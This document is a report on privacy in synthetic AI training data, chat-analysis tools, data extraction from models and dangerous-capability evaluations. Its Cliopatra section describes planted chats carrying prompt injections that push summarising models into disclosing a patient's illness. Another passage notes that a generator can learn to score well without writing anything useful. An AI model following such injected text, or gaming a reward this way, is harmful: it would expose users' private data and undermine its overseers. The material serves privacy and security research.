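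Training on synthetic instructions instead of unprotected real ones appears to reduce performance slightly on this test and more on another. The model trained on 300,000 synthetic instructions won 49.1% of comparisons against the model trained on real ones. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 public test instructions, the model trained on synthetic instructions scored 71.6%, while the model trained on the same number of real instructions scored 74.2%.

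The reinforcement learning experiment trained Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 300,000 instructions from each source. Rewards and win rates followed nearly the same curves with private synthetic instructions as with real ones, and FLAN instructions did worse. The real set had only 180,000 instructions, so that run repeated some of them while the synthetic run did not. The experiment used an existing reward model trained on public preferences, so it doesn't show whether people's private judgements of synthetic instructions would have trained a reward model as well.

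### What the budget covers

The guarantee applies per instruction rather than per user, so someone who mentions the same illness in four instructions has an ε of about 24 for that fact. Even for a single instruction, the worst-case limit at ε = 5.98 rules out almost no leakage.

Yu and colleagues' own test of leakage was more reassuring. They planted six invented instructions containing phone numbers or addresses in the training data, two once, two 10 times and two 100 times. In 100,000 sampled instructions, a generator trained without privacy protection reproduced one of the two secrets planted 10 times and both of those planted 100 times. The private generators never reproduced any, even when given the words that came before the secret.

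They also ranked each secret against 10,000 alternatives by how well the model predicted it, and reported the better rank of each pair. At ε = 5.94, that rank was 3,566 for secrets planted once, about what chance would give, and 698 for those planted 100 times. The better of two random ranks would be that low about one time in seven, so this is at most a hint that the model retained something about the repeated secrets, and six planted secrets are too few to settle the question.

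### Smaller budgets since 2024

*ACTG-ARL* (2025) reports that privately fine-tuning a generator was still the dominant way to make private synthetic text, and *RewardDS* (2025) used Yu and colleagues' method as a baseline. A data holder can instead put private examples in a model's prompt and add noise as the model picks each word, but Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that this produces on the order of thousands of examples, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that Yu and colleagues used.

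Two methods from 2026 reportedly need much smaller privacy budgets. *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses data that nobody may feed into a model, even for private training. Its generator, a three-billion-parameter model, writes conversations from prompts based on public information. For each synthetic conversation, a program with access to the private ones sums its similarity to all of them, adds noise to the total and returns only this noisy score. Reinforcement learning then trains the generator to earn higher scores.

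A generator can learn to score well without writing anything useful. Xu and colleagues therefore gave a score of zero to any text that GPT-4o judged too far from its prompt. When they removed this check in a test on medical abstracts, the synthetic text became more similar to the private text but less useful for training.

They tested the method on 2,000 conversations from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT logs that Xin and colleagues had attacked. After fine-tuning on the synthetic conversations, GPT-2 correctly predicted 45.0% of the tokens in real ones at ε = 1, 45.4% at ε = 4 and 45.3% without any noise, so at this scale strong privacy barely reduced accuracy. Fine-tuning on the real conversations gave 47% to 48% with differential privacy and 51% without, so the remaining gap comes from the method itself. Token prediction is also a weak measure of usefulness for alignment, because most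 of the words in a chat log are the chatbot's, and predicting them is not the same as answering a user well.

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, pointed out that Yu and colleagues protected the instructions but not people's choices between answers, which can reveal beliefs and habits. Their method protects an instruction, two answers and the choice between them as one record. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer a⁺ to answer a⁻, given instruction x, is

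P(a⁺ preferred to a⁻) = σ(θ · [φ(x, a⁺) − φ(x, a⁻)])

Here φ turns an instruction and its answer into a list of numbers, θ weights each number by how much it matters to the person, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the result into a probability. People with similar tastes should have similar differences between φ(x, a⁺) and φ(x, a⁻). The method compresses each difference to 20 numbers, sorts the differences into five clusters and fits one θ per cluster, with a differentially private version of each step.

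A public language model then writes five answers to each of many public instructions. For each instruction, the program picks a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely to be picked, and scores the answers with that cluster's θ. It keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a new preference pair. The private data only influence which answers are selected, so no private text enters the output. A membership attack had an AUC of about 0.51 on models trained on these pairs, even without the noise, compared with 0.62 to 0.70 on models trained on the real pairs with DP-SGD at ε = 4.

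With differential privacy at ε = 2, a small model trained on the synthetic pairs beat the preferred human-rated answers in 56.5% of comparisons on Anthropic-HH, a public set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The same model trained on the real pairs won 37.0% with differential privacy and 38.7% without. Supervised fine-tuning on the winning answers alone had already brought the model to 55.2%, which Gao and Yang attribute mainly to the strong model that wrote those answers, so the results do not show that private synthetic preferences are better than real ones.

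They say that the advantage remains when every method uses the same instructions or the same answer-writing model. Their other results show that the advantage depends heavily on which model writes the answers. On a different dataset, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct writing the answers, the synthetic pairs did worse than private training on the real pairs for two of the three models they trained. With a newer Qwen model, the synthetic pairs did much better than private training on the real pairs for all three.

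The formal guarantee is also weaker than the small ε suggests. Gao and Yang set δ to one divided by the number of records, whereas data holders usually set it lower. For their smallest reported dataset, this makes δ about 140 times the value Yu and colleagues used. Gao and Yang's pseudocode also uses the exact size of each cluster, although they describe these counts as private. With five clusters and some 14,000 records, the leak would be tiny, but audits have found that such errors can void a guarantee. Adding a little noise to the counts would easily fix this.

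The table compares the three methods. The last two columns use a different test in each row, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

| Method | One record | Source records | ε | Synthetic data | Real data, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | an instruction | 180,000 | 2.91 to 5.98 | 65.6% to 67.8% | 68.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | a conversation | 2,000 | 1 to 4 | 45.0% to 45.4% | 51.0% |
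| Gao and Yang | a preference comparison | about 14,000 | 0.5 to 8 | 9.9% to 12.1% | 8.2% |

Privacy budgets have therefore fallen from about 6 to 1 or less, which is low enough to meaningfully limit an attacker. Changes in quality are much harder to judge, because the newer tests use different tasks and far fewer records. None of the three methods protects everything a person wrote. Gao and Yang mention a 2025 method, AUP-RLHF, that protects all of a user's preference labels but not the instructions or answers.

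### Getting alignment data back out of a model

Most alignment training has no such guarantee. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested what training data could be extracted from a finished model. They used models with published training data so they could check their results.

Chatbots learn during alignment training that special markers separate the user's words from the model's. These markers rarely occur in the earlier training data, so a model associates them with alignment data. Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then wrote a user request and usually an answer. The researchers collected a million of these texts and looked for the closest match to each among the 939,000 examples from OLMo's supervised fine-tuning.

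The usual test for copying detected almost no recovered training data. It scores the similarity of two texts by the number of character edits needed to turn one into the other, and a text counts as memorised if it scores above 0.9. The test misses cases that most readers would call copies. One generated arithmetic problem had the same question, answer and working as a training example but different wrong options, and it scored 0.70. In another case, the model repeated a question about a bank loan almost word for word, but the score was only 0.43 because the training example went on to list options and reasoning.

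The researchers therefore compared meanings, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, and set the threshold for a match at 0.95. The two examples scored 0.99 and 0.97. They conservatively estimate that matching characters undercounts the extracted data at least tenfold. They chart the share of the training set they recovered but give no overall figure. The recovered text matched some examples much more closely than others, particularly those with many similar versions in the training data. The opening marker helped, but in a sample of 1,000 texts the average best match was 0.89, below the threshold.

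Barbero and colleagues matched texts by meaning, which suits their question of whether a competitor could copy a developer's valuable data but is less informative about privacy. One text that passed the threshold was about a girl 54 inches tall, while the girl in the training example was 55 inches tall. The difference wouldn't matter to a competitor, but the exact number may be all that someone wants to learn about a real person. They also didn't compare the generated texts with similar examples that OLMo had never trained on. Many of the examples are variations on standard school problems, so some matches may show only that the model had learned the type of problem.

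Exact copies are stronger evidence of memorisation, and the team found some in the output of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on maths questions. The model reproduced some of the questions word for word, even though it was rewarded for correct answers and never had to predict the questions. Training made the model more likely to generate many of them, in some cases raising the probability from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

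For supervised fine-tuning, Barbero and colleagues suggest a mechanism. Developers usually train a model to predict only the answer A to a question Q. One such training step changes the model's parameters from θ to θ′, and the probability of the question changes by roughly

log P(Q; θ′) − log P(Q; θ) ≈ η ∇log P(A | Q; θ) · ∇log P(Q; θ)

where η is the size of the step. The two gradients are the directions that make the answer and the question more likely. If they point partly the same way, learning the answer also teaches the model the question. This is a speculation rather than a tested result, but it matters for private conversations, where the sensitive details tend to be in the user's request. Leaving the request out of the training target may not keep it out of the model.

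The attack works only on open models, because anyone who runs such a model controls the markers. A company that serves a closed model inserts the markers itself, so an attacker would have to imitate them, which Barbero and colleagues consider harder but not necessarily impossible. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) recovered thousands of training examples from closed models by other means, though they studied training data as a whole and not alignment data in particular.

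### Inherited records

Developers often train a new model on the output of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. If the stronger model repeats some of its alignment data in that output, the new model trains on that data too.

Synthetic data may have a sensitive source even when its developer supplies no private text. Magpie, a method from 2024, builds instruction datasets by giving a chatbot only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collecting the requests it writes. Magpie's inventors suspected that some of these requests came from the chatbot's own training data, and Barbero and colleagues' results support this. If the chatbot was trained on users' conversations, everyone who used the resulting dataset could face the same privacy problem as the chatbot's developer.

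To see how much of the original data's value the extracted texts keep, Barbero and colleagues took about 930,000 texts extracted from OLMo, filtered them and used them to fine-tune a smaller version of the model. On most of eight benchmarks, it did about as well as a copy trained on the original data. It scored 78% against the copy's 74% on school maths, but 50% against 66% on following precise instructions. In a similar experiment with reinforcement learning on 57,000 extracted questions, the new model came close to the original on four maths benchmarks.

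Those scores show that useful training data passes from model to model, but the team didn't check whether the new model could repeat OLMo's original examples. Google's audit of synthetic emails came closer to testing this. A second model trained only on the first model's output leaked some of the emails planted in the first model's training data. Subliminal learning is weaker evidence because it concerns a model's general tendencies, not individual records.

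Models trained with the private methods can also inherit what earlier models memorised. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, so the guarantee of ε = 5.98 covers the 180,000 instructions but nothing that GPT-3.5 had memorised from its own training data. Gao and Yang's guarantee likewise doesn't cover what the public models that wrote their answers had memorised. A guarantee carries forward only from the step where it was applied. If the developer of the first model had trained it on users' conversations with differential privacy, that protection would extend to every model later trained on its output, because post-processing doesn't weaken the guarantee.

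## Private conversations in deployed AI systems

Private synthetic instructions have worked well in published experiments, but companies that run large chatbots have disclosed much less about how they handle their users' conversations.

### Training on chats and reading them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google store conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and train models on them, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026). Users can delete old chats or change their settings, but the companies may keep flagged chats for longer. In June 2025, an Anthropic post about one of its research tools still said that its models were "not trained on user conversations by default". Anthropic had removed that clause by August 2026. OpenAI's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on by default, according to Le Fil IA's *OpenAI emploie des centaines de prestataires qui lisent vos conversations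 avec ChatGPT* (2026), an automated French news summary.

People read some of these chats too. Cox (2026) used leaked documents and real prompts to report in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate ChatGPT's replies. Part of their job was to make the chatbot less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as human, which is the kind of alignment training Yu and colleagues had in mind. OpenAI replied that contractors don't see usernames and that it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

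OpenAI's admission is unsurprising, since even the best tools for removing identifiers leave some people recognisable. Removing usernames may not settle the legal question either. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court that the company collecting the data must inform users.

Contractors could rate replies to private synthetic instructions instead of real ones. But Yu and colleagues tested only single instructions, and a reviewer looking for sycophancy may need to see how a long conversation develops.

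### Apple's synthetic emails

Apple states that it doesn't train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions. It still needs to know what real emails are like to improve features such as email summaries, and in 2025 it described a way to find out without collecting any:

1. A language model writes many synthetic messages on different topics, such as an invitation to play tennis, without any knowledge of users' emails.
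2. Apple converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its language, topic and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices.
3. Each device compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and picks the closest.
4. The device reports its choice with noise, and Apple learns only which messages were the most popular overall.
5. Apple uses the popular messages to generate training or test data, or writes variations on them, perhaps replacing tennis with soccer, and repeats the process.

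This is a form of Private Evolution in which the votes come from people's own devices. Apple never holds the emails, so it cannot give them to contractors to read. Only people who have agreed to share analytics with Apple take part.

Apple uses the same noise system for custom emoji, where a device sends either its true answer or a random one. Such reports reveal only common topics, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100,000 phones choose among 1,000 synthetic emails at ε = 4. In the standard version of this scheme, each phone reports its true choice about 5% of the time and otherwise names one of the other 999 at random. An email that 2,000 phones chose gets about 197 reports. One that nobody chose gets about 95, give or take ten, and one that 20 phones chose gets about 96. Several hundred phones have to choose the same email before it can be distinguished from the noise, which matches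 Apple's statement that hundreds of people must use the same emoji term before Apple can discover it.

Apple's post gives no ε. It also doesn't specify whether the guarantee covers one report or everything a device sends over repeated rounds.

### Google's keyboard

Much of the synthetic text used to train Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has no sensitive source. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes how Google had language models pick out public text that resembles phone messages, turn articles into chats, and invent conversations from scratch. Training a small model on this text first, instead of on ordinary web text, improved its next-word predictions by a relative 22.8%. Later private training on real typing still improved the model significantly, so the synthetic text didn't replace user data.

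Gboard's private training uses federated learning, in which each phone computes an update to a shared model and sends only the update. According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), formal differential privacy guarantees in Gboard began in 2022. By 2025, every Gboard language model trained on user data had such a guarantee.

Google also uses these private models to improve synthetic text for larger ones. A small model trained on users' typing scores each synthetic example, and a second program uses the scores to give more weight to examples that resemble real typing. Google trains the language model behind Gboard's proofreading feature on the weighted examples. The scoring is post-processing, so it uses no additional privacy budget.

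Xu and Zhang describe the protection as user-level but don't give the ε.

### Anthropic's summaries

Developers also want to know what people use chatbots for. Anthropic's tool for this is Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. It uses a language model to write new text from private conversations, and Anthropic publishes some of that text. This raises a privacy problem similar to that of synthetic chats, although the tool doesn't produce them.

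A small model first answers a question about each chat, such as what the user wanted, under instructions to leave out identifying details. A program groups similar answers into clusters and drops the small ones. A larger model then writes a title and a short summary for each cluster, and another model rates the summary's privacy from 1 to 5. The system rejects summaries rated 1 or 2. Anthropic tells users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that its tests confirmed the output contains no identifiable private information.

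Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies in which outside researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, chose the questions. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers saw only cluster summaries and counts, after Anthropic's staff had reviewed every cluster. Anthropic then published the data.

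### Planted chats

None of these filters has a mathematical guarantee. In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could defeat all of them at once, using a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. For each of 100 invented patients, they added a synthetic chat describing the patient's age, gender, symptoms and medical history to 1,000 real chats from WildChat.

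An attacker knows a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which of 47 diseases is in the patient's medical history. The attacker submits chats that resemble the patient's, so that the system groups them together. The minimum cluster size then does not protect the patient, because almost every other chat in the cluster belongs to the attacker. The planted chats also contain prompt injections, which are text meant to manipulate the models writing the summary into revealing the patient's history.

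The team built copies of Clio from four families of language models. The attacker could decline to answer when no summary seemed to match.

| Models in the copy | Patients for whom the attacker gave an answer | Answers that were right | Right when guessing without the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% | 20.0% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 15.8% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 23.5% |

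The paper's headline figure of 65% therefore comes from a copy built on Qwen models. Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude, and the Claude copy leaked about a quarter as much. Leakage also fell as the number of chats grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the Claude copy exposed 26% of patients with 1,000 chats, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Even with 100,000 chats, every answer the attacker gave was right.

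The automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries, across the four copies, from which the attack extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the top rating because it detected no names or places and classed the age, gender and illness as too general to identify anyone. In a second version of the attack, at most 15% of the summaries contained the patient's age, gender or symptoms, so a human reviewer would have had little reason to remove the summaries.

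### Anthropic's reply and the outside audit

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring fixes, including better filtering and tighter access to the tool.

In August 2026, Anthropic published an outside audit of the data from its three research studies. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), privacy researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to re-identify users from the cluster summaries. They identified no one, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project whose wording had carried over into the summary. Anthropic plans to require substantially more users per cluster in future.

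The audit is good evidence about what a reader can extract from those summaries, but it did not test CLIOPATRA, because the auditors received finished clusters and could not plant chats beforehand. Anthropic considers planted chats in its threat model, but judges the attack "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the sampling window only after a study, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking. The chats would also have to be selected in random sampling and pass automated and human review.

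Annamalai and colleagues reply that opening the tool to outside researchers weakens this argument, because a malicious researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic considered that malicious researchers might smuggle a harmful request into a study's design, but not that they might also plant chats. The attack might take millions of conversations, but Annamalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report as evidence that malicious actors routinely insert that many.

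Sampling remains the strongest defence. An attack can work only if the target's chat is in the sample, which the attacker can't arrange, so an attack on a particular person would usually fail. An attacker willing to expose any of a large number of people would have better odds. Anthropic says it aims for anonymity under the EDPB's draft criteria, which require an insignificant risk for every person in the data. The dispute is over whether a rare but certain disclosure meets that standard.

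### Google's formal alternative

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar tool with differential privacy. The tool finds cluster centres with a private algorithm, adds noise to the cluster sizes and drops the small clusters. For each sampled chat, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The tool adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes each summary from the most common keywords without seeing any chat.

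The guarantee holds regardless of how the language models behave. A planted chat that manipulates the model reading it can affect only its own five keywords. The target's chat still adds at most one to each of five counts, and the noise hides a change of that size.

The noise also hides real topics. On public chatbot conversations, URANIA captured 91% of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio when it used no noise, 72% at a total ε of 17, and only 8% at ε = 5. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the private clustering, which produced about 3,700 clusters at the loosest setting and 300 at the strictest.

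Annamalai and colleagues also attacked URANIA. Depending on the models, 15% to 51% of the attacker's answers were right at ε = 25, and 58% to 100% were right at ε = 50. Both budgets are far too large for a meaningful privacy guarantee, but at ε = 25 the noise often put the wrong disease in a summary, so the attacker couldn't rely on it. Kairouz, a Google researcher, worked on both URANIA and the attack.

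Google has since used URANIA on real conversations with a much smaller ε. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people generated or edited images. Together, the statistics protect each conversation with ε ≤ 0.04 and δ = 0. If an attacker trying to identify which conversations were in the data wrongly flags 1% of those that weren't, they could correctly flag at most 1.04% of those that were. For someone with 50 conversations in the data, ε rises to 2 and the limit to 7.4%.

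Random sampling probably helps to explain how Google could afford such a strict budget. If each conversation has a probability q of entering the study, an analysis with budget ε on the sample has an overall budget of

ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

An analysis at ε = 1.6 on a 1% sample, for instance, has an overall ε of about 0.04. A company with billions of conversations can discard most of them and still have millions to study, but a hospital with a few thousand records can't. Even so, the noise was too large for Tucker-Ray and colleagues to precisely compare how people worded their requests.

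A Google system for studying how people use its Recorder app applies its privacy guarantee to each user's data as a whole. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* explains that phones encrypt the data and specify which processing the server may carry out, and that only differentially private results leave the protected hardware. Google has published the code so that outsiders can verify its claims. Slides from a 2026 conference run by the computing association USENIX give a user-level ε of 1 for the step that discovers which labels to report.

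These systems are exceptions. Annamalai and colleagues describe filter-based tools at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google itself, whose ATLAS study of Gemini use relied on removing personal details. They argue that the same kind of attack could be adapted to these tools, but they haven't tested this.

### What outsiders cannot check

Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News that once chats go into training, there is "very little transparency" about which data the companies remove or how they clean the rest. Outsiders also can't measure how often OpenAI's filter misses something before a contractor reads a chat.

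They also cannot check whether a developer turns users' chats into synthetic training sets. Developers appear to derive some synthetic material from chats. *Clio*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, states that clusters of real use informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of the model's task preferences. Those tasks were for evaluation and came from cluster summaries, not individual chats. A developer might instead make a training set by having a language model rewrite each chat separately, a method that leaked badly in Amin and colleagues' tests, or by using a generator with a strict privacy budget.

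An outsider would struggle to tell from testing the finished chatbot whether its developer had used people's chats, or had protected them with differential privacy. Users could plant unusual phrases in their own chats and look for them in later models, but a phrase that appears only a few times among hundreds of thousands of texts leaves little trace even in the synthetic text. Failing to find the phrases would therefore not show that the developer had used differential privacy or left the chats out.

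## Dangerous-capability evaluations built on sensitive material

The material behind a dangerous-capability evaluation may contain knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. This can make it sensitive even if it mentions nobody, whereas users' chats are sensitive because of the people in them.

### People, knowledge and questions

In this example, invented to avoid any real hazard, a company that makes safes wants to know whether a chatbot could help burglars. It has 300 service reports from its technicians and uses a language model to turn them into synthetic reports and test questions. Three different things could leak.

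- **A person's record.** A synthetic report describes a retired jeweller in a small coastal town who keeps uncut stones at home. The company has one such customer, and a neighbour would recognise him.
- **Hazardous knowledge.** Of the 300 real reports, 200 mention the same fault, which lets anyone open one model of safe in a minute. A synthetic report describes the fault correctly without copying a sentence or naming a customer. Anyone who reads it can now open that model.
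- **The test questions.** The synthetic questions closely resemble the real ones, and a developer trains a chatbot on them. The chatbot then does well on the real test, and the company can no longer tell how much it knows about safes in general.

Differential privacy protects the jeweller. If the generator has ε = 1 for each report, removing his report would barely change its output. But differential privacy gives the fault no useful protection, because 200 reports contain it and group privacy raises the ε for it to 200. A good private generator would learn the fault as a general fact, and a single accurate synthetic report is enough to reveal it. If only one report mentioned the fault, differential privacy would hide it, but the synthetic reports would then be useless for testing whether a chatbot has learned about it.

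Ponomareva and colleagues point out that a larger unit of privacy barely helps when many people paste the same secret document into a chatbot.

Differential privacy could in principle protect the test questions. Each question would count as one record, and the synthetic questions would reveal little about any one original. But most such tests have too few questions for this to work well.

### Nuclear secrets that nobody copied

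Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it and however they do so. Under this "born secret" doctrine, a synthetic document that states such a fact is as restricted as a laboratory report that states it, even if the generator never saw the report.

The doctrine also covers combinations of public facts. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had used public information and interviews. The government argued that the danger lay in "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", and the court granted a preliminary injunction. A set of synthetic test questions raises the same concern, because a reviewer who clears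 300 questions one at a time may miss what they reveal together.

The generator may be a problem too. Zhang and Henderson argue that an open model's weights might themselves be born secret if the public could retrieve nuclear weapons information from them. If the model is closed and the company can filter it, only its outputs might be born secret. A generator fitted to restricted documents would raise the same question. The argument is by analogy, largely from the *Progressive* ruling, which does not bind other courts.

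### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented use of synthetic data with secret material is a tool for detecting conversations about nuclear weapons. The tool grew out of tests by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA experts had been trying since April 2024 to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time a leading AI model had been used in a top secret environment.

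In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had built a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels emails. They worked as follows:

1. After a year of testing Claude, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
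2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic test prompts from them, some concerning and some benign.
4. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier using the agency's feedback, and they repeated the cycle.

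Synthetic data protected the conversations of Anthropic's users but not the information the NNSA had to keep classified, although Anthropic calls it the solution to a problem both sides had. A spokesperson told FedScoop, in *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, that to protect privacy the company generated the prompts, more than 300 of them, instead of taking them from real chats. Because the prompts did not come from users' chats, they could not leak those conversations.

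The NNSA protected the nuclear secrets by choosing what to give Anthropic. Synthetic prompts made from cleared examples won't reveal anything classified unless the model generating them learned it in training or infers it. If the examples had contained a secret, generating more prompts like them would have spread it through the test set. The synthesis gave Anthropic more test cases without the NNSA having to write and clear each one.

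If the agency's experts marked a harmless-looking prompt as concerning, their feedback would also reveal to Anthropic that the prompt touched on something important. The attack on similarity checks exploited feedback in a similar way, but it needed far more answers than a few hundred prompts would give.

### What the test results mean

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and about 80 were benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

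Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would flag none of 80 about 45% of the time. At 95% confidence, zero false alarms in 80 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.7%. If people held 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics in a month, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 false alarms.

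The results may also overstate the classifier's performance because Anthropic refined it between rounds of testing. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train the classifier as well as to test it. In its own account, Anthropic mentions only testing and refinement, and doesn't say whether the final figures come from new prompts.

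Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic, where it did produce false alarms. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that only discussed the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to capture in synthetic data. The synthetic prompts were based on the agency's idea of worrying and harmless conversations, so they were unlikely to cover what people were discussing that month.

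In real use, the classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts that members of Anthropic's own testing team sent to Claude without knowing the classifier was running. But Anthropic gives no detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic. The detection rate would be very hard to measure, because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

### The objection that there was nothing to protect

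Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry. According to the institute, she considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, Anthropic's classifier has none to protect.

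This is a good argument against the fear that Claude will recite classified documents, but a weaker one against the possibility that a model will assemble something dangerous from public facts, as Morland did. Zhang and Henderson also mention John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work. Building a weapon takes much more than a paper design, so the case doesn't show how much a chatbot would help someone build one.

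The NNSA's year of testing might help settle this, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include what the agency's experts got out of Claude. Without those results, an outsider can't tell whether the classifier guards against a serious danger or a very small one.

### Three hundred seed examples

The NNSA needed people to decide what it could share. Replacing some of that review with differential privacy would be very difficult because most evaluation sets are small, even when the secret is a single record or test question and not a general fact.

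Yu and colleagues cluster instructions and add noise to the count in each cluster. They advise choosing the number of clusters so that the average count is large enough to withstand the noise. The table applies this advice to their dataset and to a set of 300 seed examples, about the number of prompts in the nuclear test.

| Real examples | Clusters | Average count per cluster | Standard deviation of the noise | Average count ÷ noise |
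|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 1,000 | 180 | 10 | 18 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 3 |

With 300 examples in 1,000 clusters, the counts are almost pure noise. A cluster with one real example has an 18% chance of a noisy count above 10, and an empty cluster has a 16% chance. Ten clusters are better, but the noise will still reverse the order of a cluster with 35 examples and one with 25 about a quarter of the time.

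The data holder could add less noise. With ε just under 1 and δ at one in 10,000, the noise could have a standard deviation of about 4.3, which makes counts of around 30 usable. But ten counts show only roughly what the examples are about, for instance that a third of them concern equipment, and not how to write a good question. Yu and colleagues got their detail from a generator that they had privately fine-tuned on all 180,000 instructions, and 300 examples are far too few for that.

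Other private methods struggle with small collections too. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that adding noise to a model's word choices turns about 1,000 private examples into only about 25 synthetic ones, each about 200 tokens long, at ε = 10. They describe Private Evolution, in which private records vote for the closest synthetic ones, as the only method that works with fewer than about 1,000 records. But it needs high-quality public data similar to the private data. It also works poorly on unfamiliar subjects, which is a serious limitation for secret material because a model that knows nothing about the secret subject will produce poor questions about it.

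Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SelPE*, explain why voting breaks down in small collections. If n private records vote among M candidates and the noise on each count has standard deviation σ, the ratio of signal to noise is at most on the order of

n / (σ · M^(3/2))

Doubling the number of candidates therefore cuts the ratio to about a third. The ratio is a stricter measure than the last column of the table because it compares the votes for one candidate with the noise across all candidates.

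Their method splits the private records into a few batches and averages each batch instead of publishing the votes. For each batch, it randomly chooses one candidate, favouring those close to the batch's average. The language model then uses the chosen candidates as examples when it writes the next round.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on 20 private records per category, 100 to 140 in total. They trained two kinds of classifier on the synthetic records and measured how well each sorted real ones.

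| Private records | AUCs at ε = 1 | AUCs without privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of water bottles | 0.86 and 0.63 | 0.87 and 0.67 |
| Hospital triage notes | 0.65 and 0.53 | 0.75 and 0.69 |
| Loan records | 0.58 and 0.53 | 0.56 and 0.55 |

Private synthesis from 100 records can work for short, familiar texts such as product reviews, but for triage notes and loans the classifiers were often not much better than guessing. Specialised test questions are probably more like triage notes than product reviews. The privacy guarantee may also be weaker than stated, because the paper's selection formula leaves out a factor of two found in the standard version. The true ε could be up to twice as large.

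### Asking about something nearby

Evaluators can instead leave out the secret material and test related knowledge that is safe to publish. The best-known example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a public set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes the biology questions as covering "biothreat-related yet harmless knowledge" of biological processes and laboratory techniques. Evaluators assume that a model that does well on these questions is more likely to know the dangerous material too.

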